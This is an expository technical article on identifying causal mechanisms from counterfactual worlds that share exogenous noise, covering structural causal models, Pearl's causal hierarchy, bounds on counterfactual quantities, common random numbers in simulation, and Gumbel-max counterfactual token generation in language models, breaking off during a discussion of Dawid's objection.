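# Identifying causal mechanisms from interventions when counterfactual worlds share exogenous noise

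## Structural causal models and worlds that share noise

A causal mechanism is the rule that determines a variable's value from its direct causes and everything else that affects it. A structural causal model is a system of equations that express such rules. Experiments greatly narrow down what the equations could be, because an experimenter can set a cause from outside the system and record the distribution of outcomes under each setting. But an ordinary experiment can't compare two outcomes for the same case, since a patient who took the drug has no recorded outcome without it. In some systems, such as a computer program, one can rerun the same case with the same background conditions, or noise, and change only one thing. Identifying mechanisms from shared noise means working out which features of a mechanism such reruns can determine, and which assumptions can replace the reruns when they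 are impossible.

### A mechanism with two parents

Take a farm with many plots. X records whether a plot gets fertiliser (1) or not (0), Z whether it is full of weeds (1) or clear of them (0), and Y is its yield in sacks of grain. The yield obeys

Y = f(X, Z, U).

X and Z are the parents of Y, the variables in the model that enter its equation directly. U is the exogenous noise, which includes everything outside the model that affects the yield, such as soil, drainage, seed and insects. U denotes the random quantity, and u denotes its value in one plot. The noise need not be truly random. As Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, describe this tradition, the randomness reflects ignorance about hidden factors. Which factors count as parents and which as noise also depends on the modeller. If the farmer starts to measure drainage, it can move out of U and become a third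 parent.

X and Z also have equations. The noise of X includes the farmer's reasons for deciding about fertiliser, and fertiliser feeds weeds as well as grain, so X is a parent of Z. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) define a structural causal model as a set of exogenous variables, a set of endogenous variables (the ones with equations), one function for each endogenous variable, and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. They assume the model is acyclic, meaning that no variable causes itself through a chain of equations. The values of all the noise variables then determine the values of all the others.

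For the sake of arithmetic, let the plots come in four types, and let weeds always cost one sack.

| Plot type (u) | Share of plots | No fertiliser, no weeds | Fertiliser, no weeds | No fertiliser, weeds | Fertiliser, weeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 10% | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 20% | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 30% | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Each row is a response function, the function of the parents that f becomes once the noise is fixed at one value. Balke and Pearl (1994) used the term in this sense in *Counterfactual Probabilities*. They observed that however many components the noise has, it can produce only four response functions when cause and outcome are both yes-or-no variables: the outcome never happens, always happens, follows the cause, or does the opposite. One can therefore replace the noise with a four-valued variable without losing anything that matters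 to the outcome. With two yes-or-no parents, there are four parent settings and sixteen possible response functions. Wang and colleagues work in the other direction, starting from the outcomes a case would have under every parent setting, which statisticians call its potential outcomes. They define the noise as the list of these outcomes, and f picks out the entry for the given parent setting.

An intervention, written do(X = 1), replaces the equation for X with the constant 1. The other equations and the distribution of the noise stay the same. This is an assumption, usually called autonomy, and it can fail. Wang and colleagues mention treatments that change a patient's behaviour or how the outcome is measured. On the farm, a heavy spreader that packs down the soil would also violate this assumption, because the yield would respond to the spreader as well as to the fertiliser.

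The table directly gives the results of a clean intervention. Under do(X = 1, Z = 0), where the farmer fertilises and weeds every plot, half the plots yield 8 sacks and half yield 4, for an average of 6. Under do(X = 0, Z = 0), 60% of plots yield 4 sacks and 40% yield 6, for an average of 4.8. The average effect of fertiliser on weeded plots is therefore 1.2 sacks.

### Two copies of the model, one draw of the noise

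One plot got fertiliser, the farmer kept it clear of weeds, and it yielded 8 sacks. What would it have yielded without fertiliser, but still clear of weeds?

The average of 4.8 sacks is the wrong answer because the question is about this plot, with its own soil and insects. To make that precise, we write the model twice and link the two copies only through a shared set of noise variables. We set X = 1 and Z = 0 in the first copy, and X = 0 and Z = 0 in the second. Any noise value u then produces a pair of outcomes, f(1, 0, u) and f(0, 0, u). Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, call this doubled system the twin model and trace it to Balke and Pearl. Its mechanism maps two states x and x′ and one noise vector e to the pair (f(x, e), f(x′, e)), where f now stands for all the model's equations together.

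We can also do the same calculation in three steps, known as abduction, action and prediction. Suppose the farmer had tossed a coin to decide whether to use the fertiliser, so that the treatment carried no information about the plot's type.

1. Abduction: update the distribution of the noise on what happened. Only types 1 and 2 yield 8 sacks when fertilised and weeded. Their shares are 40% and 10%, so this plot is of type 1 with probability 0.8 and of type 2 with probability 0.2.
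2. Action: change the model by the intervention. Here X becomes 0, and Z stays at 0.
3. Prediction: run the changed model on the updated noise. Type 1 yields 4 sacks and type 2 yields 6, so the answer is 4 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2, or 4.4 on average.

Fertiliser thus raised this plot's yield by 3.6 sacks in expectation, three times the average effect. The two-copy picture gives the same numbers. If we draw a thousand plots and run both copies on each, about 500 yield 8 in the first copy, and of those about 400 yield 4 in the second and 100 yield 6. The two approaches agree for all acyclic models. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha, Rathore and Garain, 2025) extends this agreement to models with feedback, provided the equations have exactly one solution for almost every value of the noise.

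Abduction has to use all the evidence, including how the treatment was assigned. If the farmer had fertilised only the poor plots, those that yield 4 sacks when left alone, the presence of fertiliser would rule out type 2. The plot would then be type 1, and its yield without fertiliser would be exactly 4 sacks.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that the three steps define what a counterfactual is in a structural causal model, rather than estimate a quantity that has meaning apart from the model. It describes the updated noise as the random seed for the second run. The world runs again from the same seed with one line of code changed. So two models that agree about every experiment can still give different answers about the same plot if they differ in how the noise enters.

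### Three kinds of data and three kinds of question

Someone who does not have the table must learn about it from records, and the records can be of very different worth.

In passive observation, the farmer farms as usual and somebody records X, Z and Y. Suppose the farmer weeds every plot and fertilises only the poor ones, types 1 and 3. The fertilised plots then average 6.67 sacks and the others 6. The gap of 0.67 is a little over half the true average effect, because the two groups differ in soil as well as in fertiliser.

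A randomised trial produces unpaired interventional data. A coin flip decides whether each plot gets fertiliser, so each plot contributes one outcome under one setting. A large enough trial recovers the two distributions given earlier: with fertiliser, half the plots yield 8 and half yield 4; without it, 60% yield 4 and 40% yield 6. The records don't show whether a plot that yielded 8 with fertiliser would have yielded 4 or 6 without it.

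That link is a shared-noise pair, which consists of the outcomes of the same case under two interventions, with all exogenous noise the same in both. For weeded plots without and with fertiliser, a large collection of such pairs would contain (4, 8) in 40% of cases, (6, 8) in 10%, (4, 4) in 20% and (6, 4) in 30%, where the unfertilised yield comes first. Adding up these percentages gives the trial's two distributions, but the two distributions do not determine the four percentages. On a real farm no such pair exists, because next year's rain will differ from this year's. Statisticians call the impossibility of observing both potential outcomes of one individual the fundamental problem of causal inference.

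Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a hierarchy of three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactual (imagining). Bareinboim and colleagues work through all three in an invented model of a drug. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. On the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have.

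At the level of seeing, the drug looks excellent, because 74% of patients who took it survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. At the level of doing, it is harmful. If everyone had to take it, 25% would survive, and if nobody could, 40% would. At the counterfactual level, the drug would have saved about 2% of the untreated patients who died, since nearly all of them lacked the resistance that makes it useful. Among untreated patients who survived, only about 11% would also have survived on the drug. So the doctors were choosing well, although the drug is bad on average, and neither the raw survival rates nor a trial would have been enough to show that they were.

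The three levels correspond to the steps of the recipe. As *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes, skipping the action step gives an answer about seeing, and acting without abduction gives an answer about doing. A counterfactual needs both steps, and its answer can differ greatly from the interventional one even in a trivial case. Wang and colleagues borrow an example from an earlier textbook in which you win $10,000 if you call a coin flip correctly, but you call heads and lose. Heads and tails are equally good calls, so the interventional effect of choosing one over the other is zero. But this coin landed tails, so calling tails on this flip would have won you $10,000.

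Passive records are enough to answer first-level questions, and unpaired trials are enough for second-level ones. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that in almost every model, lower-level data leave some higher-level question open. They also remark that no experiment could draw samples for the question about the dead patients, because nobody can revive them and treat them differently. A shared-noise pair provides this kind of sample, but it bears directly only on the two settings it compares. For example, pairs that compare no fertiliser with a full dose do not show what the same plots would have yielded with half a dose.

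### What it means to identify a response

A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every model that fits the data and the stated assumptions. In *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) express this as a test of whether any two models in a fixed class that match on the available data also give the same value for the quantity. If any such pair gives different values, the quantity is not identifiable, and more data of the same kind will not help.

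In an example from Balke and Pearl, Bob goes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends and stays away from 90% of those she misses. Tonight both are absent, and we want to know the probability that Bob would have come if Ann had. Two explanations fit the attendance records perfectly but give different answers. If Bob misses some of Ann's parties because of something like illness, unrelated to what he does on nights when she stays at home, the probability is 90%. If he instead misses them because he is sometimes angry with her and does the opposite of what she does, the probability is 100%, because their both being absent tonight shows that he is not angry.

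Assumptions can close such a gap without new data by ruling out some of the models. Suppose Bob never does the opposite of Ann. He turns up at 10% of the parties she misses, so he must come regardless of her on 10% of nights. He follows her on another 80% and stays at home regardless on the last 10%. Tonight is not one of the nights when he comes regardless, so the probability that he would have come if Ann had is 80/90, or about 89%, in every model that meets the assumption.

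For the node Y = f(X, Z, U), the target is the response of Y to X with the other parent, Z, held at a stated value z. For one case with noise u, this is the function that maps each x to f(x, z, u). On a weeded plot of type 1, it maps 0 to 4 and 1 to 8. For the population, the target is the distribution of that function over all cases, which is the joint distribution of f(0, z, U) and f(1, z, U). On weeded plots, fertiliser adds 4 sacks in 40% of cases and 2 sacks in 10%, has no effect in 20%, and lowers the yield by 2 sacks in 30%. A trial is enough to find the average gain of 1.2 sacks, but a farmer who knows only that average can't tell that fertiliser lowers the yield on 30% of weeded plots.

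Recovering this response is a smaller task than recovering the noise. Suppose type 1 consists of clay plots and sandy plots with the same yields under every combination of fertiliser and weeds. We could not distinguish them using any record of yields, and no question about yields depends on the difference. The types can also be labelled 1 to 4 or named after four colours, as long as the table changes to match. More generally, Chen and Du (2025) prove in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* that models can agree on every counterfactual question even if their exogenous variables have not been fully recovered. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues likewise aim to recover f only up to changes that leave all counterfactual answers unchanged.

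## What interventions alone leave undetermined

However many plots it covers, the fertiliser trial does not show the coupling, which is the rule for matching outcomes in one world with outcomes in the other. The trial's two distributions still limit what the coupling can be.

Let t be the share of weeded plots that would yield 6 sacks without fertiliser and 4 with it. Half the fertilised plots yield 8 sacks and 60% of the unfertilised ones yield 4, so t determines the other three shares.

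| Without fertiliser | With fertiliser | Share of plots |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | t |
| 6 | 8 | 40% − t |
| 4 | 4 | 50% − t |
| 4 | 8 | 10% + t |

No share can be negative, so t can be anything from 0 to 40%. On the original farm it is 30%. On a farm where t is 0, fertiliser never lowers the yield, yet the trial gives the same results, including the average gain of 1.2 sacks. If weeds still reduce every plot's yield by one sack, trials on weedy plots don't distinguish the two farms either. The probability that the single plot that yielded 8 sacks with fertiliser would have yielded 4 without it also depends on t. It is (10% + t)/50%, which is 0.8 on the original farm but could be anything from 0.2 to 1.

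The same thing happens with continuous outcomes. In an example from *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), the noise U is uniform on [0,1]. Under action a, the outcome is Y(a) = U. Under action a′, one mechanism gives Y(a′) = U and a rival mechanism gives Y(a′) = 1 − U. Since 1 − U is also uniform, both mechanisms produce the same distribution under both actions, and no amount of data with one outcome per case can distinguish them. But if a case's outcome under a was 0.9, its outcome under a′ would have been 0.9 according to the first mechanism and 0.1 according to the second.

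### Average and individual effects

In the first of these mechanisms, the choice of action never changes the outcome, so the individual effect, Y(a′) − Y(a) for one case, is always zero. In the second, the individual effect is 1 − 2u, which is nonzero in almost every case and can be as large as 1 in either direction. The positive and negative effects cancel, so the average effect, E[Y(a′) − Y(a)], is zero, as it is in the first mechanism.

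The conditional average effect, which averages over cases that share some recorded feature, lies between the two. A farmer who records the soil of each plot can estimate one average for clay and another for sand. Each estimate covers a narrower group but still averages over the noise that remains within it. It equals the individual effect only if the effect is the same for every case in the group.

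Trial data can sometimes show that an effect varies between cases. *Counterfactual World Models* points out that a difference in the spread of outcomes between two settings is evidence of this, because the standard deviation of the individual effects must be at least as large as the gap between the standard deviations of the two outcome distributions. On the farm, the standard deviation of the yield is 2 sacks with fertiliser and about 0.98 without, so the individual effects must have a standard deviation of at least about 1.02 sacks. Fertiliser therefore can't be adding a steady 1.2 sacks to every plot. Equal spreads, however, don't show whether the effect varies. If the outcome is U under one action and 1 − U under the other, with U uniform, the spreads are equal, but the individual effects vary as widely as two uniform outcomes allow.

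### Bounds on the share of switched cases

Let X be a drug and Y a rash. In a very large trial, P(Y = 1) is 0.7 under do(X = 1) and 0.4 under do(X = 0). Given these results, the share of people who would get a rash with the drug but not without it could be anything from 30%, the difference between the two probabilities, to 60%.

To derive this, sort people by the four possible response functions. Let s be the share whom the drug switches from no rash to rash, r the share whom it switches the other way, b the share who get a rash both with and without the drug, and n the share who never get one. The trial tells us that

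s + b = 0.7 and r + b = 0.4,

and the four shares add up to 1. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives s − r = 0.3. Since r can't be negative, s is at least 0.3. For the upper bound, everyone whom the drug switches to a rash must be free of it under do(X = 0), and only 60% of people are. So s is at most 0.6. They must also have a rash under do(X = 1), but that only limits s to 0.7.

Both ends of the range are possible, as these three populations show. All of them would give the same trial results.

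| Response to the drug | Fewest switched | Independent outcomes | Most switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash only with the drug (s) | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| Rash only without the drug (r) | 0% | 12% | 30% |
| Rash either way (b) | 40% | 28% | 10% |
| Never a rash (n) | 30% | 18% | 0% |

Mixtures of the first and last populations give every value in between. In the middle population, whether a person would get a rash with the drug is independent of whether they would get one without it. The trial supports this independent coupling no more than the others.

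The calculation is a small linear program that finds the largest and smallest values one unknown share can take, given the linear equations the shares must satisfy. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) determines when larger problems, including ones with hidden common causes, also reduce to a single linear program. Solving that program gives the sharp bounds, the narrowest that the data and assumptions allow.

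The width of the interval matters for assigning blame. Suppose a patient took the drug in the trial and got a rash. The probability that she would have escaped it without the drug is s/0.7, which could be anything from 43% to 86%. This is the probability of necessary causation, which *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) describes as a formal version of the but-for test in law. A court couldn't determine from the trial, however large it was, whether the drug more likely than not caused her rash.

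A full record of her case would not, in general, settle the matter. According to *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026), even when we know every variable in the model for one case, the possible values of a counterfactual expectation form a closed interval, and each endpoint is the value in some model that fits the data.

With yes-or-no variables, the width of the interval for s is the smallest of the four probabilities in the trial, which here are 0.7, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The width is zero only if the outcome is certain under one of the settings. For example, if nobody got the rash without the drug, every rash under the drug would be a switched case.

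### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this situation is the normal one. In their terms, the counterfactual level collapses to the interventional level, relative to a given model, if every model that matches all its interventional probabilities also matches all its counterfactual ones. Experiments would then settle every counterfactual question about the model. The interventional level can collapse to the level of passive observation in the same sense. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that among acyclic models with finitely many variables, each taking finitely many values, those in which either collapse occurs have measure zero. If we drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over these models, the probability of drawing one with a collapse would be zero.

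The proof works because one can usually change a model's counterfactuals slightly without changing its experimental results. Ibeling and Icard (2021) give a simple case in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. In the original model, half of all patients recover whether or not they receive a treatment, and the other half never recover. The altered model moves a small fraction ε of all patients out of each half. One of these groups recovers only with the treatment, and the other only without it. Half of all patients still recover under either setting, but recovery now depends on the treatment for a fraction 2ε of patients.

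Raising ε to one half gives an example that Bareinboim and colleagues use. In the altered model, every patient now recovers under exactly one of the two settings. Both models predict that 50% of patients recover in either arm of a trial, but they differ on what would have happened to a patient who took the treatment and died. Without it, she would still have died in the original model and would certainly have survived in the altered one.

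The theorem holds for "almost every" model, so it allows exceptions. If X is a coin flip and Y simply copies X, experiments show that Y equals X whatever the noise, so they also determine the counterfactuals. Ibeling and Icard note that any fully deterministic model collapses in this way. "Almost every" also refers to a mathematical measure on the space of models, and natural and engineered systems are not drawn from that space at random. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues for another kind of exception. It treats a language model as a causal model whose equations can allow several outputs, and finds that all three levels then give distributions of the same form, at least for questions that condition only on the root variable.

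Ibeling and Icard prove that any set of experimental results that would settle every counterfactual has other results arbitrarily close to it that would not, and finite data can't tell the two apart. So no experiment can verify an assumption strong enough to justify arbitrary counterfactual conclusions from experimental data. Assuming that the drug never prevents a rash, a case of monotonicity, would fix s at 0.3. But the trial that gave 0.7 and 0.4 can't confirm this assumption, so it has to be justified by knowledge of how the drug works. The proofs of both theorems are for discrete variables, but the example with U and 1 − U shows that the same problem can arise with continuous ones.

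The theorem implies that some counterfactual question stays open, but others may still be answerable. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) characterises exactly which questions can be answered from lower-level information, given the causal graph. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result, since much of the field consists of finding modest assumptions under which such inferences work. The theorem also does not rule out bounds like those on the rash. Because it concerns only lower-level data, it does not limit what can be learned from shared-noise pairs.

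### The smallest error anyone can guarantee

Someone without the coupling may still have to answer a counterfactual question. *Counterfactual World Models* (November 2026) calculates how wrong that answer can be. The paper studies world models, which are learned predictors of what follows from an action. Its main example is a boat that picks a heading while a hidden current pushes it. A perfect world model can predict where boats on another heading would end up on average over all currents, but the individual question is where this boat would have ended up on that heading in the current it actually met.

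The result uses the two uniform mechanisms from above. Give an estimator the exact distribution of outcomes under both actions, which is more than any finite experiment could provide, and also the outcome y of one case under a. It must guess the outcome of the same case under a′. Everything it has to go on is the same under both mechanisms, so its guess g can't depend on which of them is true. But the right answer is y under one and 1 − y under the other. The average of the two squared errors is

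½(g − y)² + ½(g − (1 − y))² = (g − ½)² + (y − ½)².

The larger of the two errors is at least their average, so under one of the mechanisms the squared error is at least (y − ½)². The best possible estimator always returns ½. Its squared error averages 1/12 and approaches ¼ as y approaches 0 or 1. The same figures hold for the individual effect, because subtracting the known y from both the estimate and the true value leaves the error unchanged.

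A uniform outcome also has variance 1/12, which is the squared error of predicting its mean without seeing what happened to the case. So in the worst case, seeing the outcome under one action does not improve the prediction for the other. A better generative model would not help. It could infer the noise behind an outcome and reuse it under the other action, but it would fit its training data equally well if we relabelled the noise separately for each action.

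This worst-case result holds for any class of mechanisms that includes both U and 1 − U. Knowledge of the physics may exclude one of them. The same paper shows that, for many physical systems, applying the observed deviation to the other action introduces only a small error.

### Questions that need no coupling

The average effect escapes all of these difficulties because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages:

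E[Y(a′) − Y(a)] = E[Y(a′)] − E[Y(a)].

Each term on the right involves only one world. Wu and Wang turn this into a rule that a randomised trial is enough to answer a question if the answer depends only on the separate distribution of outcomes under each setting. That covers average effects, risk ratios and dose-response curves. The shares of cases that benefit or suffer harm, and the probabilities of causation, depend instead on the joint distribution of outcomes across settings.

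Quantile effects also require only the separate distributions, but they are easy to misread as effects on individual cases. A quantile effect compares, for example, the upper quartile under a′ with the upper quartile under a. In the uniform example, both are 0.75, so the effect is zero under either mechanism. But if the mechanism is 1 − U, switching to a′ raises the outcome by at least 0.5 in a quarter of cases.

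The effect of treatment on those who chose it is a borderline case. It depends on how treated people would have fared without treatment, which sounds like a question about two worlds. Wu and Wang place it at the interventional level because it depends only on two separate distributions within the treated group. Others count it as counterfactual because of its notation, but the label does not affect whether it can be estimated. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, describe experiments that sample it directly. For example, the experimenter notes which diet a person was about to choose, then assigns a diet at random. They add that no randomised experiment can do the same for the share of switched cases.

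Even a question that combines two worlds may need no coupling, provided that it uses each mechanism only once. According to Bellot, if a variable has no hidden common cause with the others and every event in the question evaluates it in at most one world, we can insert the variable's distribution given its parents.

On the farm, fertiliser also feeds the weeds. Suppose that 30% of plots are weedy without it and 60% are weedy with it, and that the noise behind the weeds is independent of the noise behind the yield. We want the average yield of fertilised plots if each had only the weeds it would have had without fertiliser. This combines weeds from the unfertilised world with yield from the fertilised one, but uses each mechanism only once. Fertilised plots average 6 sacks without weeds and 5 with them, so the average would be 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7 sacks. With the weeds that actually grow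 under fertiliser, the average is 5.4, so the extra weeds reduce it by 0.3 sacks. Every number in this calculation can be measured in trials, but the independence of the two noises remains an assumption. The share of weeded plots that fertiliser harms can't be calculated this way, because it requires both f(0, 0, u) and f(1, 0, u) for the same u.

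## Where shared-noise pairs can be obtained

Observing one plot's yield both with and without fertiliser requires running the yield mechanism twice with the same soil, weather and insects. A farmer cannot do this, but it is often easy on a computer.

### Patients and programs

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) turns the farmer's difficulty into an explicit assumption that a case can go through each mechanism at most once. The paper's example is a drug with a side effect. Even if an antidote reverses the drug's action, the patient may have built up a tolerance. Giving her the drug again is then like testing a new patient whose noise is unknown.

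With a program, we can restore everything that affects the output and run it again. The simplest case is a trained neural network with no randomness. Its weights stay fixed and the input determines everything else, so the input serves as u. We get a shared-noise pair by running the network twice on the same input and changing one internal activation in the second run.

Programs that use random numbers need more care. Most of them rely on a pseudorandom number generator, which computes a long sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Modellers use this to run a simulated epidemic with and without a vaccine on the same random inputs, a technique known as common random numbers. Its usual purpose is precision. If Y₀ and Y₁ are the outcomes of the two runs, then

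Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀).

Noise that pushes both outcomes in the same direction cancels out of the difference. The average effect is the same under any coupling, but a good coupling lets us estimate it from fewer runs. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) needed less than a tenth as many simulations for some applications. Matching the noise also lets us compare the same simulated person in both worlds.

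### Why a fixed seed is not enough

Reusing the seed gives both runs the same sequence of numbers, but the runs may use them for different purposes. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) shows this with a model in which people catch a disease independently of one another. The program draws a number to decide whether person 1 becomes infected, draws another for the incubation time if so, and then moves on to person 2. If person 1 is infected in only one run, the second number sets person 1's incubation time in that run but decides whether person 2 becomes infected in the other.

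Suppose each person has a 20% risk of infection, a vaccine cuts person 1's risk to 10%, and a person is infected if their random draw is below their risk. The seed produces the draws 0.15, 0.62 and 0.08.

| Draw | Without the vaccine | With the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Person 1 is infected | Person 1 is not infected |
| 0.62 | Sets person 1's incubation time | Person 2 is not infected |
| 0.08 | Person 2 is infected | Not used |

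Vaccinating person 1 seems to have protected person 2, although nobody in this model can infect anyone else. The program has an unintended causal path, because person 1's infection changes which random number person 2 gets. Each scenario still produces the right distribution of outcomes over many seeds, but the pairing between scenarios is wrong. The covariance in the formula above can become negative, and then sharing a seed makes the estimate less precise than using separate seeds.

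We can test for misaligned noise by adding a placebo vaccine that does nothing except use one extra random number per recipient. If the outcomes change, the noise is misaligned, but unchanged outcomes don't prove that it is aligned.

The remedy is to give each event its own noise, computed from the seed and a label such as "infection, person 2". If person 1 never needs an incubation time, that number goes unused and every other event keeps the same noise. Klein and colleagues similarly use a separate stream of random numbers for each kind of decision, and each person has a numbered slot in each stream. A vaccine can save someone who later has children, so Klein and colleagues draw each newborn's slot using a parent's random numbers. That way, the extra births don't change the slots of other newborns.

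The modeller still has to decide what counts as the same event in both worlds. Suppose a patient sees one nurse in the first world and another in the second, and both nurses are equally infectious. If the noise is assigned to the appointment, the patient gets the same random draw in both worlds. If it is assigned to the patient and nurse together, the draw changes with the nurse, and the two outcomes no longer form a shared-noise pair. Buffalo and colleagues stress that software can't make this modelling choice automatically.

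Probabilistic programs, which are statistical models written as code with random draws, raise the same issue. *MultiVerse* (Perov, Graham and colleagues, 2019) discusses a one-line program that first draws a 0 or a 1, with a 10% chance of 1. After a 1 it returns a draw from a normal distribution, and after a 0 it returns a fair coin flip. Suppose the first draw was 1 and we ask what the program would have returned had it been 0. The program never flipped the coin, so there is no noise to reuse, and by default the system makes a fresh draw. A structural causal model would draw both the normal value a and the coin flip b at the start, and use the first draw only to select between them. For a single question the two versions give the same distribution, because the original run gave no information about b. But if we ask several questions about the same case, only the structural causal model is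 sure to use the same b each time.

A program can also fail to store the noise when a single command draws a variable together with its noise. Let Y = X + Z + ε, where X and Z have variance 1, ε has variance 4, and all three are independent and normal with mean 0. In many probabilistic programming languages, one would write this as "draw Y from a normal distribution with mean X + Z and variance 4", which doesn't store ε as a variable. Suppose Y was 3, and we want its expected value had Z been 0. Given Y = 3, the expected values of X and ε are 0.5 and 2, so the answer is 2.5. A program that redraws ε gives 0.5. Perov and colleagues therefore make their system store the noise explicitly and infer it from the observation.

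### Sampling noise in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler, which is the source of the exogenous noise, picks one at random.

Suppose a model generated "blue" as its favourite colour, and we want to know how the text would have continued after "purple". Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, point out that reusing the seed is not enough here either. If we feed the edited beginning back in as a longer prompt, the sampler starts at a later position in the text, so the random numbers no longer match those used at the same positions in the original run. They instead store the random number generator's state at every position and recompute the noise from it when needed.

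We also need a rule for how the sampler turns noise into a token. Chatzi and colleagues use the Gumbel-max construction:

1. For each token w, take the logarithm of its probability, φ(w).
2. For each token, draw an independent noise value U(w) from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which P(U ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)).
3. Add the two numbers and choose the token with the highest total.

This selects each token with exactly the probability the network gave it. For a counterfactual, we keep every U(w) and replace φ with the values from the changed prompt or model. The second run can use a different model, as in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), which runs two sizes of Llama on the same sampling noise.

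If nobody recorded the noise, we can infer it from the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) does this by hindsight sampling. At each position, the observed token had the highest total. We draw this winning total from a standard Gumbel distribution and subtract the token's φ to get its noise. For every other token, we draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's φ and cut off at the winning total, then subtract that φ. The text gives no evidence about the noise beyond its end, so we sample new noise there. This is the abduction step from earlier, carried out token by token. It gives one set of noise values that could have produced the text, and another attempt would give a different set.

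With this noise, the unchanged model reproduces the original text exactly, so any difference in the second text comes from the change to the model. Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects of editing two older models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. For each edit, they generated 500 continuations of openings from Wikipedia, most of which were unrelated to the edit. The most precise method they tested, MEMIT, changes a particular fact by adjusting some of the model's weights. Even with MEMIT, the median distance between the original and counterfactual texts was about 10–15% of the maximum, counted in character edits. Methods that steer the model's internal activations, or train it further to follow instructions, changed the texts more.

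They also used MEMIT to change the model's location for the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and tested the edit on 75 sentences that placed the museum in Paris. Of the counterfactual versions, 54.6% placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Other details also changed. For example, one sentence had the Louvre founded in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre, and its counterfactual had it founded in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. Some of these changes occur because each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so one early change can alter everything after it.

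### Same probabilities, different counterfactual tokens

These results depend on the Gumbel-max rule, but other samplers give the same probabilities. A common alternative, inverse-CDF sampling, divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each with a length equal to the token's probability. It then draws one uniform random number from the interval and picks the token whose segment contains that number.

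A model samples token A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and an edit to the model changes these to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If the original model produced B, what would the edited model have produced with the same noise?

Suppose the Gumbel noise was 0.2 for A, 1.5 for B and −0.3 for C. The original totals are −0.49, 0.11 and −1.69, so B has the highest total. After the edit they are −1.41, 0.58 and −1.22, and B still has the highest. This holds for any noise that gave B the highest total before the edit, because the edit multiplies the probabilities of B and C by 1.6 and that of A by 0.4. It therefore raises the totals of B and C equally and lowers that of A.

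With inverse-CDF sampling, B originally covers the interval from 0.5 to 0.75. After the edit, A covers 0 to 0.2, B covers 0.2 to 0.6, and C covers 0.6 to 1. If the uniform number was 0.7, reusing it changes the token from B to C.

| Original token | Token after the edit | Gumbel-max | Inverse-CDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 20% | 20% |
| A | B | 15% | 30% |
| A | C | 15% | 0% |
| B | B | 25% | 10% |
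| B | C | 0% | 15% |
| C | C | 25% | 25% |

Both columns match the model's probabilities before and after the edit. But if the original token was B, Gumbel-max always keeps it, while inverse-CDF sampling changes it to C 60% of the time. Inverse-CDF sampling also depends on the order of the vocabulary. If we order the tokens B, A, C, it always keeps B too.

The property that protects B is called counterfactual stability. The chosen token can be replaced by another only if the change multiplies the other token's probability by a larger factor than its own. Chatzi and colleagues consider this desirable because it keeps the counterfactual text close to the original. They warn that it can fail when the model samples only from the most likely tokens, as is common. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that Gumbel-max counterfactuals always make the observed token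 more likely. In the table, a model that originally produced A has a 40% chance of producing it again after the edit, compared with 20% in a fresh draw.

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the data don't determine this choice. They prove that if a sampler adds independent noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, the noise must be Gumbel to match the model's probabilities. They justify using such a sampler by its simplicity and its long use in models of human choice.

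### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid objected to this way of reasoning in 2000. *Causal Structure Learning* (Heinze-Deml, Maathuis and Meinshausen, 2017) summarises his argument that, because nobody can observe the noise under two different interventions at once, any claim about how the noise under one relates to the noise under the other is untestable in principle. One such claim is that a patient's noise would have been the same without the drug.

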